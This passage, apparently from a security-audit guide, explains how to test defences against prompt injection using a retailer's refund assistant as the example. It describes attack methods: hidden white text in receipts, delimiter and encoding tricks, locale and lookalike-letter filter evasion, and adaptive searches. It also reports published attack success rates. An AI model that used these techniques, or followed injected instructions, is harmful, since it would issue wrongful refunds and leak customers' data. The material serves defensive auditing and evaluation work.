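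SAFE-AI also supplies interview questions with sample answers. One question is about the platform's input validation against indirect prompt injection, and its sample answer is a sentence with a blank for the name of the checks. The retailer could fill the blank with the brand name of its filter. The questions on penetration testing cover only the tests' frequency and scope. This is inquiry, the weakest of the four kinds of evidence. A few sample answers go further, such as one that describes detecting poisoning by comparing a model's results with a set of human-checked answers. Kressel and colleagues offer the questions as a supplement to an assessment plan, which would have its own tests.

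Google's *Controls*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), is much shorter. It briefly describes each control and lists the risks it addresses and who can implement it. In Google's *Risks*, a "model creator" trains or develops models and a "model consumer" builds applications with them, so the retailer is a model consumer. Google donated SAIF data to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, in September 2025, and the coalition plans to keep updating the resulting risk map (Coalition for Secure AI, 2025). An auditor who uses *Controls* or the risk map should record the version.

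SAIF's division of responsibility is useful for the owner column, but it could mislead the retailer. SAIF lists input validation, output validation, and adversarial training and testing as controls against prompt injection. It lists limits on an agent's permissions under other risks, such as "rogue actions", so an auditor who looked up only prompt injection would miss the gateway, which is probably the retailer's most dependable protection.

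The second problem is that the retailer might overlook poisoning, even though anyone who can edit its help articles can poison what the assistant reads. Google assigns the controls for data poisoning to model creators, and in most cases also to model consumers "if storing models". The retailer rents its model and stores none, so it might conclude that it has nothing to do.

The third mapping comes from RAND, an American research institute. Users of its *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) answer questions about their system and receive advice on which controls to adopt. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* explains that it ranks controls by a weighted sum of the threats each one addresses. The ranking therefore reflects how much a control could reduce risk and isn't based on tests of any particular control. RAND presents it as a starting point.

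For products that customers use, RAND puts strict input validation first. Its short list leaves out the control closest to a refund limit, which is giving the model only the privileges it needs, though the fuller list in RAND's *Operate* includes it. That order is probably wrong for the refund assistant, because a limit in the gateway can be enforced every time, even though it addresses only a few threats, while a filter addresses many threats imperfectly.

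Published mappings can also conflict with a company's design. SAFE-AI recommends human approval for all actions to protect against excessive agency, but the retailer deliberately lets the assistant refund up to $50 without approval. The auditor should describe the $50 limit in the control column, rather than copy the recommendation as if the retailer followed it, and record in the working papers who accepted the difference and why.

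### Controls that exist only as instructions

One serious error, even in a table that looks complete, is to list a control that exists only in the system instructions. For example, the retailer might tell the model never to refund more than $50 and record this as a refund limit. OWASP warns that prompt injection can bypass such controls.

The auditor can check by sending a request for $51 to the gateway, bypassing the model. If the payment goes through, there was no limit outside the instructions. Published lists don't always distinguish controls written in the instructions from controls enforced outside them. One control in RAND's full list has the company define the model's role and make it ignore changes to its core instructions. RAND says this mitigates prompt injection, but a company could implement it entirely in the system instructions.

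### One test for many controls

Suppose the auditor submits 500 attack tickets and none produces a wrongful refund. The retailer has a filter, a model trained to resist attacks, a gateway and a monitoring system. If the filter stopped every ticket, no attack reached the other three controls, so this test doesn't justify marking them as effective.

The records for each trial show which control acted. The auditor has to test the other controls separately, for example by sending forbidden requests directly to the gateway. To test the monitoring system, the auditor must run an attack that should raise an alert, then check whether anyone responded.

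Broad mappings encourage this mistake. Google maps red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, to "all" risks. RAND maps one monitoring control to 19 threats in its list for products used inside a company. Both mappings may be reasonable advice about what to adopt, but a monitoring test that simulates a stolen password doesn't show that the same system would detect a prompt injection.

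### Treating a crosswalk as proof

A crosswalk is a table that links the requirements of one standard to those of another. Two linked requirements may overlap only in part, so passing an audit against one standard usually doesn't show that the retailer also meets the AI Controls Matrix, even if a crosswalk links the two.

Good crosswalks specify how requirements are related. NIST's *set theory relationship mapping* is a type of crosswalk that classifies each link and gives the reason for it. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) applies this method to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It lists NIST's requirement GOVERN 1.0 as a "subset of" the Secure Controls Framework's control AAT-01, and notes that the requirement "intersects with" another of its controls, GOV-02. A company that fully meets AAT-01 should therefore meet GOVERN 1.0, though the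 reverse may not be true. Meeting GOV-02 covers only part of GOVERN 1.0, so the auditor would have to test the rest.

Even the same code can refer to different threats. RAND follows an older edition of OWASP's Top 10 and uses LLM02 for insecure output handling, while Jannawar follows the 2025 edition and uses it for sensitive information disclosure. An auditor who combined their tables by code would match tests for one threat with controls for the other. Adding the edition to every code prevents this, as it does for AISVS requirement numbers.

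### Blank rows

A blank cell in the test column could mean that the threat doesn't apply, that nobody had time to test it, or that someone tested it and forgot to record the result. Readers will tend to assume the most reassuring of these, so the auditor should write either "not applicable", with the reason, or "not tested".

OWASP goes further and treats gaps in coverage as findings. In its guidance on document retrieval, it states that "an untested ingestion path is a finding, not an assumption of safety." If the auditor tests the refund assistant through web chat but has no access to the email channel, the report should include a finding that there is no evidence about the email channel. This does not mean that the channel is insecure.

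Every audit leaves something untested, so this rule needs a limit to avoid an endless list of findings. OWASP's approach is to define the minimum coverage in advance, including which parts of the application to test, how deeply and with how many attacks. The auditor can then report gaps against that minimum. Jannawar's tests, for example, use a library of 279 prompts that covers six of OWASP's ten categories. An application could resist every prompt and still have no result for the other four categories. If the agreed minimum was all ten, the report needs a finding for each of those four.

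## Testing controls against prompt injection

Several controls can help prevent a malicious ticket from causing a wrongful refund. The OWASP AI Exchange chapter *Input threats* arranges such controls in seven layers and describes the weakness of each. Separating instructions from data, detecting attacks in the input and training the model to resist attacks make the model less likely to follow injected instructions. Tool limits, human approval and output checks reduce the harm if it follows them anyway.

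### Separating instructions from data

The application separates instructions from data by marking text from outside, such as a ticket or a receipt, and telling the model to treat it only as information. The marks may be delimiters around the text or labelled fields for different kinds of message. The model still processes everything as one text, so the marks don't guarantee that it will ignore instructions in the outside text.

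*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on AI agents that did banking, messaging and travel tasks. A second model kept rewriting the planted attacks according to what had worked. One defence put delimiters around every tool result and told the agent never to follow instructions between them. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 52.4% to 46.8% on GPT-4o-mini and from 8.7% to 5.4% on GPT-5.4-mini, but didn't help on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A retailer could therefore implement delimiters correctly and still face most of the original risk.

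### AIS-15, stage by stage

Control AIS-15 of the AI Controls Matrix requires this separation. The Cloud Security Alliance groups the audit steps into four stages: inquiry, population, inspection and testing, and evaluation.

For the inquiry, the auditor interviews the product managers, designers and engineers responsible for the prompts and obtains the design documents. Specific questions work best, such as which component joins the system instructions, the ticket and the help articles, what marks the end of the ticket, and what happens if a customer types that mark. If nobody can answer one of these questions, the auditor has found a way the control could fail and can test it.

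The auditor next defines the population, which is the full inventory of AI features. It should include the job that summarises each day's tickets for managers, because that job also feeds customers' text to a model, perhaps without the delimiters the chat assistant uses.

The third stage starts with inspection. For each sampled feature, the auditor checks that the company's server assembles the complete prompt, that the system instructions stay apart from customers' text until then, and that the application removes or neutralises anything in that text that resembles a delimiter. The auditor then tries to break the separation in five ways:

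- typing delimiter sequences into user inputs
- putting text that reads like an instruction into data fields
- changing the encoding of the input to get past filters
- using special characters or escape sequences
- submitting content with an unusual format or structure

In the evaluation, the auditor judges how well the boundaries hold, whether the approach suits the application and whether other defences back it up.

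The guidelines list these kinds of bypass attempt but don't specify a number of attempts, attacker strength or pass mark. One auditor could spend ten minutes trying each kind once with examples from a blog post, while another could spend a week refining attacks against this particular assistant. If the first found nothing and the second obtained four refunds, both would have followed the guidelines, but their reports would contradict each other. Auditors therefore have to set the number of attempts, attacker strength and pass mark in the test plan before testing starts.

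The list of attempts doesn't mention attachments or retrieved documents either. An auditor who typed all five kinds into the chat box would test only direct injection. A receipt can reasonably count as a "data field", so the auditor should send the attacks through attachments too.

Two results would count as failure. If even one customer's delimiter reaches the model intact, the code that should have neutralised it has a fault. If the delimiters work as designed but too many attacks still succeed, the weakness is in the design.

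### Input detectors

A detector, such as the retailer's input filter, may block suspicious text, remove part of it or raise an alert. Some detectors match known phrases, while others use a trained classifier or a language model to assess whether the text is an attack.

The auditor inspects which channels and file types the detector reads, how sensitive it is, who can change its sensitivity, and what happens to a flagged ticket. How the software prepares text for matching also affects detection. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of a server configured for Turkish. When it converts "IGNORE" to lower case, the capital I becomes a dotless ı, so the word no longer matches "ignore" on a list of suspicious words. Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones can also prevent a match.

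To reperform the control, the auditor sends attacks in every supported language and file type and records whether the detector flags each one. OWASP AI Exchange recommends measuring the miss rate separately for each language. If the retailer serves customers in Spanish but has only English results, it has no evidence that the detector works on Spanish tickets. The control fails if the miss rate exceeds the pass mark in any supported language, or if the detector never scans a channel it is supposed to cover.

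A more basic problem is that an attack doesn't have to look like an instruction. Ma and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked an agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had added text to the bill that read like an ordinary notice of a change to the payee's account. The detector let it through and the agent paid the attacker. A receipt could also carry a false purchase date or an invented note of a manager's approval. A detector that looks for instructions is unlikely to catch either, but the gateway can check the purchase date against the order system.

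### The model's own resistance

The retailer's auditor can't examine how the provider trained the model to resist planted instructions. But the auditor can inspect the provider's published test results and check whether they cover the version the retailer uses and whether the model had access to tools during testing.

For reperformance, the auditor runs a copy of the application with the detector switched off, so that every attack reaches the model. The result is a failure if attacks succeed more often than the retailer assumed when deciding how much protection to add.

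Models vary widely in their resistance to prompt injection. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases on each of five models without extra defences. Attack success rates included 36.1% on GPT-4.1, 24.6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% on Claude Fable 5 and zero on GPT-5.5. They warn that stronger attacks than those they tested might succeed against GPT-5.5.

A low attack success rate means little without the completion rate for honest tasks, as their result for a much weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, shows. Only 2.1% of attacks succeeded, but the model also completed only 27.8% of honest tasks. The attacks may have failed partly because the model could seldom carry out anything complicated, including an attacker's instructions.

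The wording of the task also affects how often attacks succeed. Ma and colleagues found that 32.3% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini without defences succeeded when the user specified the action and its details, compared with 79.2% when the user left the choice of action to outside material, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The higher figure is rough because it comes from only 24 cases. But if the retailer's email assistant has a standing instruction to resolve each ticket, the ticket determines nearly everything the assistant does. Testing it only by asking it to read out the date on a receipt would make it look safer than it is.

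### Sending attacks through the application

Separation, detectors and the model's training all face the same attacks, so one procedure can test them together. These are the steps that OWASP recommends, applied to the refund assistant:

1. **Collect attacks.** The auditor takes a set from a public collection or a testing tool and checks that it covers the main strategies, such as overriding instructions and disguising them through encoding. Attacks whose harm the retailer would accept go to one side, in case it changes its mind.
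2. **Tailor them.** An attack that makes the assistant swear reveals nothing about refunds. The auditor writes tickets that seek refunds the returns policy does not allow.
3. **Pair each attack with a detector of harm.** For these tickets, it is an automatic check of the gateway's log and the payment ledger for a refund on the test order.
4. **Use the real input path.** The tickets go through the ticket form, so they meet the same filters as a customer's ticket. Some carry the attack in an attachment, to test indirect injection.
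5. **Vary the attacks.** The auditor changes words, encodings and formats, because a detector may recognise only the original version.
6. **Repeat them.** Each attack runs many times, with the model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings that customers get.
7. **Judge the severity.** The application fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. OWASP advises assuming that attackers already know the attacks in the set.
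8. **Rerun the test.** This should happen regularly, and at least before deployment, with an updated set of attacks.

OWASP has testers judge severity after they see the results, which suits a developer looking for weaknesses. The retailer's table of tests already defines the harmful outcome and the pass mark, so the auditor needs the seventh step only for harms that nobody foresaw.

Under this procedure, a company may also accept an attack that succeeds but raises an alert, if the company's response limits the harm. That could work if the retailer sends refunds overnight and someone reads the alerts every afternoon. If refunds are immediate, the alert comes too late to stop the payment. The auditor should give credit for alerts only after testing the response.

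### What the gateway's record shows

Suppose the auditor uses a test order from last winter, which is too old for a refund. The auditor adds white text to the white background of a receipt, instructing the model to refund the order, and submits 200 tickets with variations of this attack. The filter blocks 150. The model ignores the instructions in 38 of the remaining 50 tickets and requests a refund in the other 12. The gateway holds nine of those requests for a person's approval because they are for more than $50, and it pays the other three.

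The attack success rate is 1.5% if the approver rejects all nine and 6% if the approver accepts them all. The retailer's limit is 2%, and even the lower rate needs an allowance for chance.

The auditor counts refunds from the gateway's record and confirms them in the ledger, rather than relying on the assistant's replies. The gateway's record needs enough detail to serve as evidence. OWASP AI Exchange recommends logging the tool, its arguments, the identity behind the request, whether a person approved it, and the decision with its reason, in storage that the agent can't modify. The entries for each ticket should share an identifier, or the auditor may not be able to match a refund to the attack that caused it.

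The model's 12 failures out of 50 cover only the attacks that got past the filter, so the auditor still needs the run without the filter to measure the model's own resistance.

### Requests sent straight to the gateway

In this example, the gateway received only 12 requests, all for the test customer's own order, so it never had to refuse a request for another customer's order. A new model version or a better attack could produce such a request, which is why OWASP recommends sending crafted requests directly to the gateway, without the model.

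The auditor logs in as a test customer and sends requests such as:

- a refund of exactly $50, which the gateway should pay, and one of $50.01, which it should hold for approval
- two refunds of $50 for the same $50 kettle
- a refund of 50 in a currency worth more than the dollar
- a refund on another customer's order
- a refund to a card that did not pay for the order
- store credit, through the function that everyone had forgotten
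- a refund with a negative amount or with no amount at all

Every request except the valid $50 refund should get the same result each time, either a refusal or a hold for approval. A single wrongful payment counts as a failure.

The auditor inspects the rules and checks who can change them and whether anyone did during the audit period. The auditor also tries to bypass the gateway by using the assistant's own login to request $51 directly from the payment system. If the payment system accepts the request, anyone who obtains that login can bypass the gateway.

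OWASP AI Exchange describes three increasingly strict limits on an agent's rights. The agent can have only the rights of the customer it serves, only those its task requires, or only those it needs at that moment. Under the strictest limit, the retailer could suspend the refund function after the assistant opens an attachment, so that the assistant could only recommend that a person issue the refund. To test this, the auditor opens an attachment and then sends an otherwise valid refund request in the same session.

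Even a perfectly enforced $50 limit would not have stopped the three wrongful refunds in the example, because each was for less than $50. A gateway that checked the purchase date against the order system would have refused them. The more of the returns policy the gateway can check, the less depends on the model, though the gateway still can't verify whether the kettle arrived broken.

### Human approval

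How well human approval works depends on what the approver sees and how much attention they have left. The auditor inspects the approval screen first. If the assistant writes the summary on that screen, a prompt injection could make it describe a wrongful refund as routine, so the amount, the dates and the customer's history should come straight from the order system. The auditor also reviews the approval records, because someone who approves 400 refunds a day, at five seconds each, and never refuses one is probably not checking them.

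To reperform the control, the auditor arranges with the approvers' manager to mix wrongful test refunds with real ones on an ordinary working day, and to stop any approved test refund before money moves. OWASP suggests testing whether urgent wording, confusing explanations or approval fatigue can defeat a check that works under normal conditions. The control fails if approvers accept more test refunds than the retailer agreed to tolerate. Any refund above $50 that goes through without approval is a software fault.

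*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) also warns that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Even a vigilant person may miss some attacks, such as data that an agent has hidden in an email using invisible characters. Approval is therefore better suited to refunds, where an approver can see everything that matters, than to long messages.

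### Output checks

Output checks look for forbidden text, such as another customer's address, and for links and images that could leak data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe attacks in which a chatbot's reply includes an image from the attacker's website, with a customer's data in the image's URL. The customer's browser requests the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker.

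The auditor inspects the checks to see whether they cover emails and internal notes as well as chat. To reperform the checks, the auditor feeds known forbidden text and images into the output stage of a test copy, then observes what reaches the browser and whether the browser contacts an outside address. Any forbidden item that gets through is a failure.

Many assistants send their replies a few words at a time, which can defeat a filter that checks each piece separately. If a phone number is split between two pieces, the customer may already have the first half when the filter recognises the whole, yet the log may record a successful detection. OWASP AI Exchange proposes testing for this by splitting the same text in every possible way and confirming that the customer always receives exactly what the filter would have released if it had seen the whole text at once.

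An output check can't reverse a refund, because the tool has already run by the time the assistant replies. In the retailer's table of tests, the output check belongs with the threat to customers' data.

### Harmless tickets

Most of these controls can also block legitimate use, so OWASP recommends testing applications on harmless input, which it calls positive testing. Support tickets are especially difficult for detectors because honest customers often give instructions, such as asking the retailer to cancel an order, use a different address or ignore their last message.

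The auditor can start with old tickets that staff resolved correctly, with personal data removed. The sample should include awkward tickets, such as those with pasted error messages, photographs or several languages. The auditor runs each ticket with the control on and with it off, then counts how many tickets the control wrongly blocked and how many customers did not get a refund they were owed.

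Both counts are necessary because some detectors delete a suspicious sentence and let the rest of the ticket through. If that sentence described the damage, the assistant may refuse the refund even though the log shows no blocked ticket.

Ma and colleagues found large differences in how much detectors interfered with honest work and with attacks. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini completed 66.7% of honest tasks, and 52.4% of attacks succeeded. With a detector called PIGuard, those figures fell to 43.9% and 28.0%. With another, PromptGuard, they fell only to 63.2% and 49.4%.

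Wrongly blocked tickets also cost money. Suppose the retailer receives 20,000 honest tickets a month and its filter wrongly sends 3% of them to staff, at a cost of $4 in staff time each. That is 600 tickets and $2,400 a month, more than twice the $1,000 in wrongful refunds the retailer will accept. The retailer may still want the filter, because attacks could cost far more without it. But the person who sets the tolerable rate for attacks should also set a limit for wrongly blocked tickets before testing, and count any result above that limit as a failure.

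### Designs that limit a fooled model

Some developers design applications on the assumption that attacks will fool the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. They describe six design patterns that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
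|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get it to pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about that document |
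| Dual model | One model has tools but never reads untrusted data; another reads the data but has no tools | Corrupt the values that pass between them |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted data arrives, and ordinary software runs it | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the action that came before the reply |

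Two suggested designs for a furniture retailer's chatbot are the action selector and context minimisation. An action selector could safely send a customer to the returns form, but it couldn't read a receipt and decide on a refund, which is much of why the retailer built the chatbot.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) keeps more of that ability. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025 as a working version of the code-then-execute pattern. In the refund assistant, a privileged model that hasn't seen the receipt would write a short program to look up the order, read the claim on the receipt and pay if the policy allows it. A quarantined model with no tools would then read the receipt and return the values the program needs. The software running the program records where each value came from and applies security rules before every tool call.

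An attack in the receipt can therefore change a value but can't instruct the privileged model, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach. If a sandbox permits email, an attack can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can block the message because of where its contents came from.

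CaMeL would leave the retailer with two weaknesses. First, the receipt could still supply a false purchase date, and the program would pay based on that date. A rule that dates must come from the order system would prevent this. Second, CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, but the retailer's users are strangers who may be attackers. If the privileged model reads what a customer types, the customer can influence the program directly. The retailer would do better to make its own standing instruction the trusted request and treat the whole ticket as untrusted data.

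An auditor can test such a design by submitting the same request with a clean receipt and with a malicious one, then comparing the resulting programs. Different values are expected, but a new tool call is a failure. Peters-Gill and colleagues made this comparison on a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The programs of the database agent and the coordinating agent didn't change. But the coordinating agent pasted a summary of the data into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

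If the refund assistant passes a summary of each ticket to a separate refund agent, the auditor should compare that agent's programs too. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed the flaw by sending data between agents through a separate channel that the planning model can't read. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channel.

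This protection can stop agents from completing many legitimate tasks. The table shows Ma and colleagues' results from attacking single agents with and without CaMeL.

| Model | Honest tasks completed: no defence | With CaMeL | Successful attacks: no defence | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
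| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

With CaMeL, the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by about half on average. The tradeoff looks worst for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose completion rate fell by 30 percentage points even though attacks rarely succeeded without CaMeL. Stronger attacks might have made CaMeL more worthwhile.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. On a different set of professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across their five models, but by 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel between agents reduced completion for those two by less than one further point. These tests used no security rules about where data may come from, so the results don't account for the effort of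 writing such rules or the legitimate work they would block.

Other designs interfere less with honest tasks, but how much they interfere can vary sharply with the task. Progent limits an agent's tool calls to a policy based on the user's request. On GPT-5.4-mini, Ma and colleagues found that it cut successful attacks from 8.7% to 1.5%, while completion of honest tasks fell only from 77.2% to 73.7%. On a second set of tasks, which included shopping, both models they tested with Progent completed fewer than 7% of honest tasks. The retailer therefore can't rely on published figures to predict how such a design would affect honest requests, and should run its own harmless tickets through it before choosing. As its assistant has only a few tools, adding more of the returns policy to the gateway may prevent many of the same losses from attacks with less interference.

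## How strong the test attacks must be

In the example, the auditor sent 200 malicious tickets and the assistant paid three wrongful refunds. How reassuring that is depends on where the tickets came from. If the auditor copied them from a public collection, an attacker who studied this particular assistant might succeed much more often.

A static attack set is a fixed list of test attacks, chosen without regard to the defence under test. The attacker revises an adaptive attack in response to how that defence behaves. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recommended adaptive tests in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, its January 2025 report on the hijacking of AI agents through indirect prompt injection. When the institute repeated its attacks, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases'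 *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*.

### What a fixed list can show

A static set of attacks gives strong evidence when the application fails. If a publicly available attack produces a refund, anyone can find that weakness in the retailer's application.

Passing a test made up of public attacks is much weaker evidence than failing it. The filter's developer may have trained it on the same attacks, or on others with similar phrasing, and it may detect little else. The model may also have learned to ignore those attacks before anyone added a filter. Either way, the auditor learns how the application handles the attacks on the list, but very little about how it would handle others.

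Static sets are still useful. They take little effort to run, and because the attacks stay the same, the auditor can compare one version of the assistant with the next.

A varied static set, which adds reworded and re-encoded versions of the known attacks, is somewhat better. The auditor can also include attacks refined against other applications, such as the library Ma and colleagues published from their AutoDojo tests. The set is still static because nobody revises it after seeing how this assistant responds, but it will expose a filter that only matches known phrases.

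### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) attacked 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences are meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's rules. The defences work by changing the prompt, training the model, filtering text or relying on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

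The researchers used four families of attack:

- Gradient methods calculate from the model's internal values which changes to the text would help the attack.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success.
- Search has a model propose new versions of an attack, then keeps and modifies the best.
- Human attackers write and refine attacks themselves.

All four attack methods repeat the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring it, selecting the best and trying again. For each defence, the researchers picked the methods they thought most likely to work, and success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences.

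Their best-known result concerns two defences that only change the prompt. One uses delimiters and the other repeats the user's request after any outside text. These let through as little as 1% of static attacks but over 95% of adaptive ones. The full results, in which the adaptive attack is the automated search, vary more by model:

| Model | No defence: static | No defence: adaptive | Delimiters: static | Delimiters: adaptive | Repeated request: static | Repeated request: adaptive |
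|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 28% | 99% | 21% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 0% | 47% | 0% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 28% | 99% | 25% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 1% | 99% | 4% | 99% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained to resist injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack alone would have shown that delimiters were weak. On GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attacks succeeded less often than in the headline result, but still far too often for a refund assistant.

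The search could usually rely on familiar tricks, such as encodings, other languages, unusual formats and disguises like fake system messages. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy. Searching made it possible to find out which trick worked on this target and then improve it.

The human attackers took part in a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69% with up to 800 tries per scenario. This comparison favours the humans, because many people attacked each scenario but the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. An auditor who hires one tester for a week therefore can't assume that the tester will match the contestants' combined result.

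Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which plan tool calls before reading untrusted data, because the attacks would inevitably have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are strong evidence against trusting static tests, but they don't show that every kind of defence fails.

### What the 2026 studies add

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven defences and an undefended model, using the most successful attack of each type against each defence. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for static attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some defences that had looked strong against static attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

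These figures probably overstate the effect of adaptation. The static rate comes from 420 cases, but adaptive attacks on all 420 would have cost too much, so He and colleagues ran those on 40 cases they had selected as vulnerable. Easier cases would raise the success rate even if the attacks were no better. The researchers were also proposing their own defence, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in the others. An auditor with a small budget can avoid the case-selection problem by running both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases.

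Ma and colleagues did use the same cases for static and adaptive attacks. Their attacker is more realistic, since it sees only how often each attack succeeds and has six rounds to improve it. On GPT-4o-mini, the detector PIGuard stopped every static attack but let through 28.0% of adaptive ones. DataFilter, a model that removes suspected instructions from text, let through 12.6% of static attacks and 33.4% of adaptive ones. PIGuard's increase was much smaller on some other models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it was from zero to 4.6%.

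Against CaMeL, however, static and adaptive attacks had nearly the same low success rates. Rewording an attack helps it get past a filter that checks wording, but does little against a rule that restricts where payment details can come from.

### Which rate to report

The 28% from AutoDojo and the 95% or more from Nasr and colleagues aren't directly comparable because they count success differently. In Nasr and colleagues' automated search, a scenario counted as broken if any of up to 800 tries worked. AutoDojo took one finished attack for each target and counted the cases in which it succeeded. Contest organisers often report the share of all submissions that succeeded, which can look reassuringly low even when the defence has failed. Fewer than 1% of contestants' submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with delimiters, but the contestants still broke it.

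The retailer's limit of 2% applies to malicious tickets, so the auditor needs to know how often a finished attack works. Suppose an automated search sends 400 tickets while refining an attack, and eight produce refunds. That is also 2%, but most of those tickets were early drafts. A real attacker would send the final version, which might work seven times out of ten. The auditor should therefore let the search finish, stop changing the best attacks, and measure their success rate with new tickets.

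The score that the search tries to maximise also matters. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, without exposing any real weakness in the defence, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand. The refund assistant's auditor can avoid this problem by using the number of refunds in the test ledger as the score.

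### Why the test needs a baseline

A baseline is the result of running the same attacks on the same application with the control switched off. Without one, the auditor can't tell how much the control contributed.

With no added defence, the static attack in AutoDojo succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in one of 389 cases (0.3%). With the PIGuard detector switched on, it never succeeded. The detector could therefore have prevented at most one successful attack. The low rate reflects the model's resistance to that attack and is not evidence that the detector works, although a vendor could truthfully say that no attack got through.

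The baseline attacks also have to be strong enough. On GPT-5 Mini, Nasr and colleagues' static attack failed every time, with no defence and with each of the seven they added. Their adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 47% with delimiters and 75% with the detector PromptGuard. So delimiters may have helped on that model, whereas PromptGuard apparently didn't. An auditor who used only the static attack would have given the undefended model and all seven defences the same perfect score.

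Attackers must also put equal effort into both runs. In the human contest, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Contestants differed in skill and chose how much time to spend on each challenge, so the rates partly reflect who took part. An automated search is easier to control, because the auditor can give it the same number of tries in both runs.

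The auditor should also restart the attack search once the filter is on. Reusing the attacks from the baseline run would make the second test static, because those attacks were not adapted to the filter.

### When a search finds nothing

An automated search can fail because the defence is strong or because the search is poor. Either can produce a success rate of zero.

In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) present a new method for training models to resist injection. On a Gemma model, it reduced the success rate of static attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, an automated adaptive attack trained by reinforcement learning, but its reward stayed at exactly zero in most combinations of model and defence. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and limited their claims to static attacks.

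This was the right decision, because an attack that is refined using its earlier results needs some partial success to build on. If every version scores zero, there is no basis for choosing which one to refine, and the search is little better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues reduced this problem by having another model score each failed attempt from 1 to 10, so that the search could build on near misses.

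If the search finds nothing even in the baseline run, with the filter off, the auditor has learned almost nothing about the filter and should repair or replace the search. If the search succeeds easily with the filter off and fails with the filter on, that is evidence that the filter works, but only against that kind of search with that budget.

When one attack search fails, a different one might still succeed. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive methods the same number of tries as their own, AutoDojo. Against DataFilter on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 33.4% of cases, the ordinary static attack in 12.6%, and the best of the four earlier methods in 5.7%. An auditor who used one of the earlier methods would have reported a lower success rate than with the static attack.

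AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the static attack, especially against weak defences, partly because the researchers didn't let it return the attack it started from. A real attacker has no such rule and would use whichever attack worked. The auditor should therefore try both attacks and report the higher success rate for each target.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test of this kind cannot prove a defence robust and can show only that a strong attempt to break it failed. The auditor's report should therefore describe the attempt, including the search method, the model that wrote the attacks, the number of tries and what the attacker could see.

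### Nine configurations and one that held

A search for attacks may also stop too soon. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) planted three secrets, including an access token, in an assistant's system instructions. They used an automated attacker that sent the assistant ten messages a round and learned from the replies. They ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, one of which had no defence.

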